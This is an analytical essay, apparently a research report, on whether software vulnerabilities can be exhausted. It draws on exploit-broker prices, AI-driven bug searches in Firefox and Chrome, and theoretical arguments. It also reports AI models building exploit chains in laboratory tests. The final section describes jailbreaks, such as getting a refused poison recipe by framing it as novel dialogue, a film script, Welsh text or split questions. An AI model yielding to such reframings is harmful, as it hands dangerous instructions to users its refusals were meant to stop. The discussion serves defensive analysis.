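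The iPhone also shows that exploit prices can be high even when many usable flaws exist. Coruna, another attack kit, contained five complete iPhone exploit chains and 23 exploits in total, according to Help Net Security. It targeted iPhone software released from 2019 to 2023, when brokers were offering $2 million or more for one zero-click attack. The 23 exploits would not all have worked on the same version, and some may have used flaws that Apple had already fixed, but there were still more than a handful of usable iPhone flaws.

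### The iPhone surplus of 2019 and 2020

Prices for some iPhone exploits fell while exploit prices generally rose. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its maximum price for a one-click iPhone exploit chain with persistence from $1.5 million to $1 million, according to SecurityWeek. In Vice's *Exploit sellers say there are more iPhone hacks on the market*, one buyer said it had started refusing some iPhone exploits because there were so many. Crowdfense's director agreed that more chains were on sale, but said not all were good enough for intelligence work.

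On 13 May 2020 Zerodium announced that for two to three months it would not buy iPhone exploits that run code through Safari, escape the sandbox or gain higher privileges, because it had received so many (full announcement in iMore's *Software bug dealer says it won't buy iOS exploits*, 2020). It also expected lower prices for one-click exploit chains without persistence, meaning those that don't survive a reboot. SecurityWeek reports that Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said only pointer authentication and the difficulty of achieving persistence were keeping iPhone security from "going to zero".

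Flaws for several steps of an iPhone attack were in surplus within a year of Zerodium offering $2 million for a complete zero-click attack. A complete attack can stay expensive because one step is hard, even if attackers have more flaws than they need for the others.

The surplus does not show that iPhones had more vulnerabilities than before. An analyst at the security company Digital Shadows told SecurityWeek that Apple's high bounties had led more researchers to examine the iPhone. Flaws also stay in the software when researchers sell exploits to a broker instead of reporting the flaws to Apple.

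### AI and the cost of exploits

No public evidence from 2026 shows that AI has changed the price of a phone or browser exploit chain. The available price data for the year cover criminal forums, where the Russian security company Bi.Zone found that prices had not changed. CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that zero-day exploits for business equipment, or for taking control of a system, started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* gives roughly similar averages for 2023 and 2024, at $60,000 to $100,000 for the main types of exploit.

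Bi.Zone said demand had held steady because well-known AI tools could not yet write a complete working exploit. Later demonstrations cast doubt on this explanation. In October 2026 the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain from three flaws in six days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) values the chain at $250,000 and adds that Google has fixed all three flaws. The same month, Anthropic said that an unreleased model had built five working chains in laboratory tests. The targets included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

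These results make it likely that AI has reduced the work of building a chain, but they don't show by how much. One success in six days doesn't establish the average work per chain, because that average has to include failed attempts.

The cost of finding individual flaws has fallen more clearly. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that the startup depthfirst found 21 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg with about $1,000 of computing, or under $50 each. Turning a flaw into an exploit costs more. Pesoli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox. Two attempts succeeded, but only in a test version without some of the browser's protections, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped both.

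In May 2026 Pesoli and colleagues predicted that unverified reports of flaws would become cheap, while reliable exploit chains would keep their value because buyers also pay for secrecy, exclusive use and good timing. The October demonstrations do not contradict this, because a chain that works in a laboratory may not be reliable or stealthy enough for an intelligence agency. Attackers may still have more exploits to use. AI Central cites a Google report that they used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, although better detection could account for some of the increase.

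Future price changes will be hard to interpret because attackers and defenders can both use AI. If AI made flaws ten times cheaper to find, the $1.6 million chain in the example would cost $160,000, even though the phone had just as many flaws. If defenders then used the same AI to find and fix 90 per cent of the flaws, the cost would return to $1.6 million, and a comparison of the prices before and after would not show that the phone had fewer flaws.

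## Vulnerability trends in Firefox and Chrome

Exploit prices are mostly secret, but browser makers publish the number of vulnerabilities they fix with almost every update. Firefox and Chrome are also a hard test of whether vulnerabilities run out as they are fixed. Attackers want flaws in browsers because a browser runs code from every website a user visits. Staff, bounty hunters and fuzzers have searched both browsers for well over a decade, while developers have kept adding new code. In 2026 both makers began to search much more of their code with AI models, and their monthly fixes rose more than tenfold. If those searches are using up the flaws they can find, monthly fixes should later fall sharply.

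### Before the AI searches

Shi and colleagues studied a Firefox record that averages about 180 vulnerabilities a year between 2011 and 2020. In 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs every month, with 136 in the first half of the year and 122 in the second, according to a Mozilla chart reported by Willison (2026). The two datasets use different counting rules, so they don't establish a rise since 2020, but the yearly number had clearly not dwindled.

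Google fixed fewer than 1,072 security bugs in the 23 major Chrome releases before version 149, according to *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026). That is an average of fewer than 47 per release over about two years.

*After-Life Vulnerabilities* (Massacci, Neuhaus and Nguyen, 2011) compared six versions of Firefox, from 1.0 to 3.6. It found that the code changed slowly and that many vulnerabilities also affected older versions that Mozilla no longer maintained. Each version inherits most of its flaws from earlier ones, so vulnerability counts for different releases include many of the same flaws. Mozilla switched to much more frequent releases in 2011, and *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) found no clear sign that this had made vulnerabilities more common.

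### What AI models found in Firefox

The first large AI search of Firefox used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nearly 6,000 files of C++ code. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, the search produced 112 separate reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 as security bugs, including 14 of high severity, and fixed them in Firefox 148 in February 2026.

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing machines, as it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. As in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the model works on one file at a time and checks its guesses by running the program. Mozilla essentially tells the model that the file contains a bug and asks for a test that triggers it. Requiring a test filters out most of the plausible but wrong reports that had made earlier AI searches impractical. Other parts of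 the system discard duplicates and pass the remaining reports to engineers.

Mozilla first ran the system with Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox. Monthly fixes rose from 25 in January to 61 in February and 76 in March. Mozilla then switched to the stronger Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in all of 2025.

| Who or what found the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
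|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

The last two rows total about 78 bugs, more than three times the 2025 monthly average from all sources. Some of the outsiders may have used AI, and Mozilla was paying unusual attention to security that month, with over 100 people contributing code.

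Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. The Next Web says that the 14 high-severity bugs from the earlier search equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity bugs Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies about 75 for that year. At that rate, the 180 fixed in Firefox 150 would be more than two years' worth.

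The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models. Mozilla had improved its search system between the two counts, and it credits both better models and better ways of using them. It had also found dozens more bugs with its own methods after the first reports, according to Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). Still, Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in code that people had just searched with Opus 4.6, so the earlier search was far from finding them all.

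Mozilla published details of 12 reports from this work, including a 15-year-old bug in the code for form captions and a 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Another bug resembled the FFmpeg flaw. Firefox stores the number of rows a table cell covers in a field that can hold values up to 65,535, and it normally reduces larger numbers to fit. It skipped this check for cells set to extend to the end of the table, so such a cell overflowed the field if it covered more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years. Mozilla chose the 12 reports somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show the average age of the 271.

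Outside researchers had previously escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by making the prototypes in the browser's privileged process unchangeable by default, instead of fixing each case. Mozilla's logs show that the model tried this route many times and that the change stopped it. This change had apparently removed a whole group of vulnerabilities, including ones nobody had found.

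### Bugs, entries and severity ratings

Mozilla counts individual bugs in its blog posts but CVE entries in its security advisories, and one entry can cover many bugs. The advisory for Firefox 150 has 41 entries, three of which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs found inside Mozilla. If each of the other 38 entries covers one bug, Firefox 150 fixed about 354 bugs.

Mozilla has since stopped bundling the memory errors its staff find, and now gives each one a separate entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced the change in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* and warned that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security. Firefox 161, released on 24 November, fixed 110 vulnerabilities, according to IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026). The number of entries has therefore risen from 41 to 110 since April, even though the number of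 bugs fixed has fallen from about 354 to about 110.

Business Standard reports the sharpest rise for Chrome, from 11 fixes in a 2025 update to 433 in an equivalent update in July 2026. It adds that Google itself reported 401 of the 433, which leaves 32 from outsiders. Software makers don't have to list flaws that their own staff find, and Mozilla notes that some browser makers have not given them CVE identifiers. If the 11 in 2025 were mainly outside reports, it is fairer to compare them with the 32, which gives about a threefold rise instead of a fortyfold one. Google's milestone totals give a steadier baseline. Chrome 149 and 150 had 1,072 fixes in total, an average of 536 per milestone, which is more than 11 times the earlier average.

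Severity ratings don't match between the browsers either. Mozilla reserves "critical" for bugs that are already public or being exploited. Google rated 21 flaws critical in its 1 December update, although it knew of no attacks that used them, according to Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026). Mozilla would probably have rated most of these "high".

### Firefox since April

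Mozilla has released new Firefox versions faster since September, and by late autumn one came out every two weeks, so a fair comparison has to cover equal periods. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) provides the figures for Firefox 159, and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) provides those for Firefox 160.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Time since previous release | Bugs fixed | Per two weeks |
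|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | April | about four weeks | about 354 | about 177 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | two weeks | 167 | 167 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | two weeks | 99 | 99 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | two weeks | 110 | 110 |

The two November releases together fixed 209 bugs, about 40 per cent fewer than Firefox 150 did over a similar period. After this modest fall, Mozilla was still fixing bugs nearly ten times as fast as in 2025. The table leaves out May to September and the small updates between releases, so it cannot show when the fall began or whether it was steady.

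Who found the bugs is more informative than the total number. Mozilla's own team found at least 316 bugs in Firefox 150, or 158 per two weeks. In Firefox 159 it found 102 per two weeks, about a third fewer. Over the same period, the number found by outsiders rose from at most 19 per two weeks to 65. OpenAI reported 41 of those 65, and Mozilla credited 34 of the 41 to Codex Security, OpenAI's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities.

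This could mean that Mozilla's search was gradually using up the flaws it could find, while people with other tools still found plenty. It could also mean that Mozilla cut back its search after an exceptional effort in April, or that the April release contained fixes for several weeks of accumulated finds. In May Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and their system was still searching only selected files and functions.

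### Chrome since June

Google has used language models to help find Chrome vulnerabilities since 2023, at first to write better fuzzing tests. In 2025 an AI agent called Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. In early 2026 Google built a new system that used its Gemini model to search much more of the browser. One early find was the flaw that had survived for more than 13 years. It let an attacker who had taken over the process that displays a page escape the sandbox and make the main browser read the user's files. Google later let the system use other companies' models too, and gave it a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code changes.

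The next table gives the available counts for desktop Chrome. Google announces each update in a notice with the same title. A typical one, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for 20 October, lists who found each flaw and when it was reported. Four counts come from the press. VPNCentral's *Chrome 149 Update Fixes 429 Security Issues* gives the first two, ASCII.jp's *Google Chromeに213件の脆弱性 最新版に更新を* gives the count for 3 November, and IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) gives the count for 9 November. Particle News' *Chrome 149 patches 429 vulnerabilities in single update* (2026) gives the number of critical flaws in Chrome 149.

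| Date in 2026 | Update | Fixes | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Chrome 149 | 429 | 22 |
| June | Follow-up to 149 | 74 | – |
| June | Follow-up to 149 | 33 | – |
| July | July update | 433 | – |
| 25 August | Chrome 152 | 327 | 10 |
| 20 October | Chrome 156 | 353 | 6 |
| 27 October | Follow-up to 156 | 52 | 4 |
| 3 November | Chrome 157 | 213 | – |
| 9 November | Follow-up to 157 | 9 | – |
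| 17 November | Chrome 158 | 204 | 6 |
| 1 December | Follow-up to 158 | 229 | 21 |

The rate of security fixes in Chrome had not begun to fall by December. The number of fixes in each new version halved between June and November, from 429 in Chrome 149 to 204 in Chrome 158, but Google also halved the time between versions from four weeks to two. The weekly rate was therefore similar, at about 107 fixes for Chrome 149 and 102 for Chrome 158. *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome* (Shah, 2026) links the faster schedule to the growing number of bugs. The follow-up to Chrome 158 fixed more flaws than Chrome 158 itself, and the six updates from 20 October to 1 December contained 1,060 fixes, almost as many as Google had made in all of Chrome 149 and 150.

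However, fixes reach users long after somebody finds the flaw, so the number of flaws found could have dropped earlier. Between late March and mid-May, Google's own searches found dozens of the medium-severity flaws fixed in Chrome 152, so those flaws waited about three to five months for a fix (Google, 2026). An outside researcher had reported another of the release's flaws in September 2021, nearly five years before. More serious flaws were fixed sooner. The critical flaws that Google itself found in that release had waited between 47 and 92 days, and all six critical flaws in Chrome 156 had waited 17 days or less. Some of the summer's fixes therefore came from a backlog built up in spring, but the critical flaws fixed in October did not, because they had only just been reported.

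The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 22 per cent in Chrome 152 (71 of 327) to 89 per cent in the update of 1 December (203 of 229). Part of the rise is probably because Google uses follow-up updates for urgent fixes and leaves minor ones for the next version. Even so, Google was still fixing many serious flaws in December.

To tell whether all this shrank the pool, we also need to know how many flaws new code added. Shah reports that in May, Google's AI agents stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. If the agents caught only one new flaw in ten, about 180 a month would still have reached users. Google fixed at least 536 flaws in Chrome 149 and its follow-ups, so the pool would have shrunk by several hundred. New flaws would have kept pace with the fixes only if the agents caught fewer than about one in 28. The catch rate is unknown, but one that low seems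 unlikely for a system that found so many flaws in old code. Chrome's pool probably shrank in the summer of 2026, though we could not tell this from the number of fixes.

### Searching the same code again

By autumn 2026, Google and Mozilla had both been using AI to search their browsers for vulnerabilities for more than half a year. If one thorough search could find nearly all of them, later searchers should have found few.

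Google reported nine of the ten critical flaws fixed in Chrome 152 in August, but only three of the 16 fixed in the updates of 20 October, 27 October and 17 November. Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported 12 of the others, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported one. According to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026), Ge also reported ten of the 21 critical flaws fixed on 1 December, and Anthropic had reported 62 flaws in total by Chrome 156.

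A newer model may explain this, since most of Ge's critical reports date from October, when Anthropic described its unreleased chain-building model. But Google mentions help from Claude in its notices for only five of the first 12, and doesn't identify the version. Ge's skill or a different way of using the model may matter as much.

Google has kept finding serious flaws in ANGLE, a graphics component that translates drawing commands for different graphics cards. Big Sleep searched Chrome's graphics code in 2025. Google fixed 17 high or critical flaws in ANGLE on 25 August 2026, more in October, and another five that it rated critical on 1 December. The earlier searches had evidently missed some flaws, unless developers added the latest ones afterwards. We cannot rule that out, because the notices don't show when the faulty code was written.

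Firefox shows the same pattern. All 41 flaws that OpenAI reported in Firefox 159 were high severity, and they made up more than a third of the high-severity total. None of them was a sandbox escape. Mozilla's own team found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes fixed in that release, and it had built its system to look for those first. OpenAI and Mozilla seem to have been good at finding different kinds of flaws.

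### Flaws that attackers used

Of the people who look for browser flaws, attackers matter most to users. If AI had removed most of the flaws attackers could find, the number of browser zero-days they exploit should have dropped.

The number of Chrome flaws that attackers are known to be using has not dropped so far. IBTimes Australia reports that Google patched the eighth such flaw of 2026 on 9 November, and it had patched eight in all of 2025. Counts this small can vary a lot by chance. If the underlying rate had halved to four a year, the chance of seeing at least eight by that date would be about one in 40, so a halving is unlikely. The figures are consistent with a fall of a quarter.

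A steady count could hide a change in either direction, since attackers can also use AI and Google may now detect attacks faster. The eighth flaw was in the code that processes XML, a common data format, and Google patched it three days after an anonymous researcher reported it. The same update fixed another flaw of the same kind in that code, found by a different researcher.

Firefox's code is public, so attackers can often study a fix before users receive it. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes a laboratory test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked GLM 5.3, an AI model, to build attacks from the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model broke into six versions by combining several flaws. One of these flaws was previously unknown, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.

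Mozilla responded on 29 October with a plan to publish some fixes at different times, depending on which layer of defence they repair. An attacker who used a fix to find a flaw in the page-display code would then have fewer hints about how to escape the sandbox. Faster releases also help by shortening the time in which a fix is public but not yet installed. Both measures matter more as the number of fixes grows.

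## Whether the pool is finite, and whether that matters

AI searches had not exhausted the flaws in either browser by December 2026. Mozilla believes that the number of flaws is finite and that searchers can find them all, in which case more searching might still exhaust them. Others argue that software never runs out of vulnerabilities, and in 2026 two researchers published what they call a formal proof of this.

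### Sparse or dense

In his 2014 essay, Schneier asked whether the US National Security Agency should report the software flaws it finds or keep them for spying. He thought the answer depended on how many flaws there were. If they are sparse, fixing one may also stop a rival who already knows about it from using it. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones.

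Schneier believed vulnerabilities were plentiful, but he still wanted the government to report almost all of them. He argued that different people tend to find the same easy flaws, and that tools and coding practices can remove many of these flaws at once.

Geer disagreed about the number. In a speech that he later quoted in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014), he said vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all. Under his proposal, the government would offer ten times any competing bid and publish everything it bought. The high prices would attract more searchers, and publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless. Geer thought this would work if vulnerabilities were sparse "or even merely numerous". If they were dense, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers.

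Publishing the flaws a government has bought disarms a rival only if the rival holds the same ones. A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) similarly argues that patching may miss the attackers' flaws, even in a sparse pool, if attackers and defenders search in opposite ways.

Geer (2015) raised the more radical option of abandoning patching and replacing software so quickly that attackers face a moving target. He also asked whether software makers who keep patching should disclose their repairs or hide them. Rescorla's argument is relevant to disclosure because, when the pool of vulnerabilities is dense, attackers may gain more from studying a public patch than they lose from the repair.

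In this debate, a "dense" pool of vulnerabilities is one that is practically inexhaustible. Such a pool can still be finite, and Geer's own example had 6,000 vulnerabilities. In mathematics, an ordered set is dense if there is always another member between any two, as with fractions. Spring found that this definition does not fit vulnerabilities, because they have no natural order.

### The argument from computability

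Spring argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. He starts from a theorem about Turing machines, idealised computers with an endless tape for memory. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

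The same limit applies to security. For any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then publishes the user's passwords. The second program leaks the passwords only if P stops, so a tool that could detect every such leak could also decide whether P stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, so no single method can find all the vulnerabilities in all programs.

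Real computers have limited memory, so Spring's argument also depends on Turing machines still being a good model of them. He gives two reasons to think they are. First, a network connection or a person at a keyboard can supply unlimited input. Second, even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, while searching 10^77 is already infeasible. Even if a verification tool could reduce each kilobyte of memory to one logical statement, roughly 10^1,000,000 combinations would remain. These are good reasons to think that nobody can check a modern program by trying every state.

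It does not follow that "there are always more vulnerabilities." Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but a particular program can still be free of flaws, and its developers may be able to prove it. Spring accepts that methods can exist for particular programs. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of flaws, because one missing check can make an enormous number of states unsafe, and one fix can remove them all. Spring's figures are counts of states, even though he counts equivalent states as one vulnerability.

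Spring's argument does support the narrower conclusion that searching a large, ordinary program cannot confirm that no vulnerabilities remain. Developers can prove more if they restrict what a program can do. Spring describes a formally verified part of Windows that reads network messages, and a prototype Boeing helicopter whose flight software was written partly in restricted languages.

Such proofs cover only the rules that were written down. A faulty design can satisfy all of those rules, and when an organisation adopts a new security rule, behaviour it used to accept can become a vulnerability without any change to the code. This is a better reason than the halting problem to expect that a list of vulnerabilities will never be final.

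### The Vulnerability Factory

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos try to settle the debate with an example. Their Vulnerability Factory is a 622-line program that starts with 11 functions, each containing one classic flaw. Every time it runs, it reads a counter n, writes a new module with five more flaws, compiles the module and adds one to the counter. The flaws vary with n. One of them, for example, copies text of any length into a space of 16 + n bytes. After k runs, the number of vulnerabilities is

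11 + 5k

After 200 runs there are 1,011, and enough runs will exceed any number that anyone cares to name.

The arithmetic is right, but the pool is still finite after any number of runs. It grows because the program keeps writing new code. In the simple model, the Factory has an inflow of five vulnerabilities per run and no fixes. It shows that inflow can continue without limit, but not that unchanging code can contain unlimited vulnerabilities. A developer could stop the growth by deleting the generator, or by correcting the five mistakes in its template so that later modules are sound.

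Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate several objections:

- **The program contains only 11 vulnerabilities when it starts.** They reply that vulnerabilities lie in the paths a program takes as it runs, not only in its source code, and that a program can treat data as new code.
- **The new flaws are copies of the same five mistakes.** They reply that the CVE rules count flaws by component, that each module is a separate component, and that a developer can fix module 7 without touching module 42.
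- **The flaws are deliberate.** They reply that the proof concerns how many flaws exist, not how they arose.
- **A real counter has a limit.** They reply that the proof concerns an idealised machine, and that even the real program could produce about 10.7 billion flaws, far more than anyone could manage.

The last two replies are fair, but the first two conflict. The flaws count separately only if the modules are separate components that the program creates later, but they belong to the original program only if the modules are already part of it. A developer can fix an ordinary flaw on a rarely used path today because it is already in the code, whereas the Factory's thousandth module does not exist until the thousandth run.

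Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also conclude that the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite. That is true of all the programs that people could ever write, but only a finite amount of software exists at any moment. They acknowledge that their proof does not show that any individual program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that it may still be possible to patch every flaw in a well-engineered program.

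Tools that write software are a practical counterpart to the Factory. In 2014 Geer reported that colleagues were seeing web applications of more than two gigabytes, with 20,000 variables, which only machines could have written. He said machine-made flaws might change his view of scarcity, though he could not yet say in which direction. A faulty generator can copy one mistake into thousands of programs. Correcting the generator protects later programs, but somebody still has to patch each existing copy.

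### Mozilla's claim

When it announced the 271 fixes in Firefox 150, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all.

Any one version of Firefox almost certainly has a finite number of vulnerabilities. The code has a finite number of lines, so if developers count vulnerabilities by the changes needed to fix them, the total must be finite too. But it could be 50 or 50,000.

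For the second half, Mozilla relies on its engineers' experience: they had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and the AI model could not, and they had not seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla infers that future models will not uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because Firefox has a modular design that people can reason about.

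A search can find examples of every kind of flaw and still miss individual flaws. OpenAI, for example, reported 41 more high-severity flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had been searching with AI for months. The second observation covers only the flaws that the model found, so it is not evidence about flaws that neither people nor the model can yet find. Engineers may also overestimate what people could have found unaided, since a flaw is easier to understand once somebody has pointed it out.

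Mozilla also argues that defenders could take away a key advantage of attackers without finding every flaw. If people can find flaws that machines miss, an attacker can spend months of expert work finding just one, while defenders cannot put that much work into every part of the browser. If machines can find everything that people can, defenders can search the whole browser with little expert work, and the attacker loses this advantage.

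Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as search tools improve, or faster. In the earlier example, with 20 new vulnerabilities a year, making search ten times better reduced the pool to 10. If more complex code doubled the inflow and halved the rate at which searchers found each flaw, the pool would settle at 40. Mozilla's forecast therefore depends on keeping code understandable, which it calls essential for browsers and operating systems.

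### One attacker and ten million hours

A finite pool can still be too large to empty. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines that Windows 2000 has a million bugs and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

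Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, with a 10 per cent chance that Paddy's bug is among them. With a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, testers find one bug every 1,000 hours on average, so the figure for Paddy is right. But at that rate Brian's 10 million hours yield 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total, so both of his figures are ten times too high. Anderson uses the same bugs with correct figures in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), and notes that even a defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of finding the attacker's bug first.

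The correction strengthens the argument. Anderson expected Brian to find Paddy's first bug within ten years, but the chance of that is only about 10 per cent. By then Paddy would have about nine bugs that Brian didn't know about.

Anderson considered three things that could reduce Paddy's advantage. First, perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers, still far fewer people than Brian needs. Second, one change may remove many flaws together, as when a new compiler prevents a common memory error. Android's move to memory-safe languages and Firefox's unchangeable prototypes both worked this way. Third, developers can make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make application developers' work harder.

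### How much of the pool has to go

If all the flaws are equally easy to find, the average time an attacker takes to find one is inversely proportional to the number left. The table applies this to Anderson's example, assuming that the maker fixes every bug Brian finds and adds no new ones.

| Share of bugs removed | Paddy's average search for a bug | Time Brian needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 hours | – |
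| 1% | 1,010 hours | 1 year |
| 10% | 1,110 hours | 11 years |
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 69 years |
| 90% | 10,000 hours | 230 years |
| 99% | 100,000 hours | 460 years |

Paddy would not notice the loss of a tenth of the bugs, because luck affects the length of a search far more. When the average search takes 1,000 hours, one search in ten takes less than about 105 hours and one in ten takes more than 2,300. Brian has to remove half the pool to double Paddy's work. If the US government bought and published 10,000 of these bugs under Geer's plan, Paddy's search would be only 1 per cent longer.

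Much smaller reductions can help if some flaws are easier to find than others. In the earlier example of 100 easy vulnerabilities and 1,000 hard ones, searchers initially find 60 flaws a year, of which 50 are easy. Removing all the easy ones shrinks the pool by only 9 per cent, but the next flaw then takes six times as long to find. Removing 100 hard ones instead would increase that time by less than 2 per cent. So Schneier can be right both that vulnerabilities are plentiful and that fixing them is worthwhile.

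This benefit becomes more expensive as the easy flaws disappear. Using models of software reliability, Anderson shows that if flaws vary widely in difficulty, the rate of failures after t hours of testing is about

K/t

where K depends on the original quality of the code. To make an attacker's next search ten times as long, defenders must do ten times as much testing in total as they have done so far. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results fit this pattern, since under this formula each doubling of total effort adds the same number of finds.

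Better tools can help either side. In the next table, the bugs are again equally difficult, and Paddy and Brian both get a faster search tool. The table shows the position after Brian has used the tool for a year.

| Speed of search | Bugs left | Paddy's average search for a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 990,000 | 1,010 hours |
| 10 times faster | 905,000 | 111 hours |
| 100 times faster | 368,000 | 27 hours |
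| 1,000 times faster | 45 | 22,000 hours |

Tools that are 10 or 100 times faster leave Paddy better off, because they shorten his search by more than Brian's fixes lengthen it. With a tool 1,000 times faster, Brian nearly empties the pool, the outcome Mozilla hopes for. But the maker would have to fix almost a million bugs in a year, and Paddy could find one every hour at the start of that year.

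If flaws vary widely in difficulty, Anderson's formula predicts no such reversal. A tool that finds every flaw ten times faster helps both sides equally. Once defenders have tested with the new tool for as many hours as they had with the old one, an attacker needs as long to find a flaw as before. Whether AI favours defenders therefore depends less on whether the pool is finite than on how the flaws vary in difficulty and whether defenders use the new tools first.

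### Three different targets

Software makers could aim for a program with no vulnerabilities, for one with none that anybody can find at a given cost, or for one with none that attackers use.

Only the first target requires an empty pool. Code that does not change has a finite number of vulnerabilities, so its maker might remove them all, but could not confirm this by searching for more. The target is realistic mainly for small components whose developers can prove that the code meets its specification.

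The second target resembles Mozilla's older aim of making exploits too expensive for almost everyone. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more than it is worth. He expects the price of flaws to rise as they become scarcer, until somebody finds it worthwhile to search again. But a higher price still excludes attackers who cannot pay it, and every buyer has a limited budget.

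A maker can test this target. If a team searches for H hours and finds nothing, the maker can be about 95 per cent confident that finding a flaw by the same methods takes more than H/3 hours on average. To support a claim that attackers need an average of at least 10,000 hours, the team would have to search for about 30,000 hours and find nothing. The result would hold only until the code changed or somebody developed a better method.

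The third target depends on what attackers choose to do, and they have used only a small share of the catalogued vulnerabilities. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that attackers may not need many exploits. If three or four products run on 90 per cent of machines, one working exploit for each puts all those machines at risk. Attacks could therefore continue when few vulnerabilities remain, or stop while many remain because attackers have found an easier way in.

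Spring's advice to invest in fast patching and resilient systems makes sense even if the pool of vulnerabilities is finite, as long as attackers have the resources to find the next flaw.

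## How failures of trained models differ from vulnerabilities in code

AI developers also search for failures in trained models and correct them, often one at a time. A failure is an output or action that the developer meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a poison. Correcting failures one by one leaves fewer to find only under certain conditions, which ordinary code meets fairly well but trained models often don't.

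### Five conditions and a paired example

A pool of vulnerabilities in code can shrink because these things are at least roughly true:

- People can tell flaws apart and count them.
- A fix removes the flaw and stays in place.
- The fix leaves the rest of the program unchanged.
- People agree on what counts as a flaw.
- Defenders search where attackers search.

A program might set aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copy in whatever the user types. A longer name would overwrite the neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker take control. A developer can fix this by adding a bounds check, a line that rejects any name over 64 bytes.

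A chatbot built on a large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It calculates each prediction from billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training it on examples. Such a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a certain poison but give the recipe if the user asks for it as dialogue in a novel. An input that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. This failure comes from the weights rather than from a faulty line of code that the developer could delete, so the developer trains the model on similar conversations paired with refusals. The training changes the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely.

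### Failures that shade into one another

Every name over 64 bytes triggers the same flaw, and developers count it once because one line of code stops them all. The chatbot's user could rephrase the request as a film script, write it in Welsh or split it into several innocent-looking questions. If training the chatbot to refuse the original request also stopped the film script but not the Welsh version, the developer might count two failures. But the developer could learn this only after the training, and training on different examples might have given a different result.

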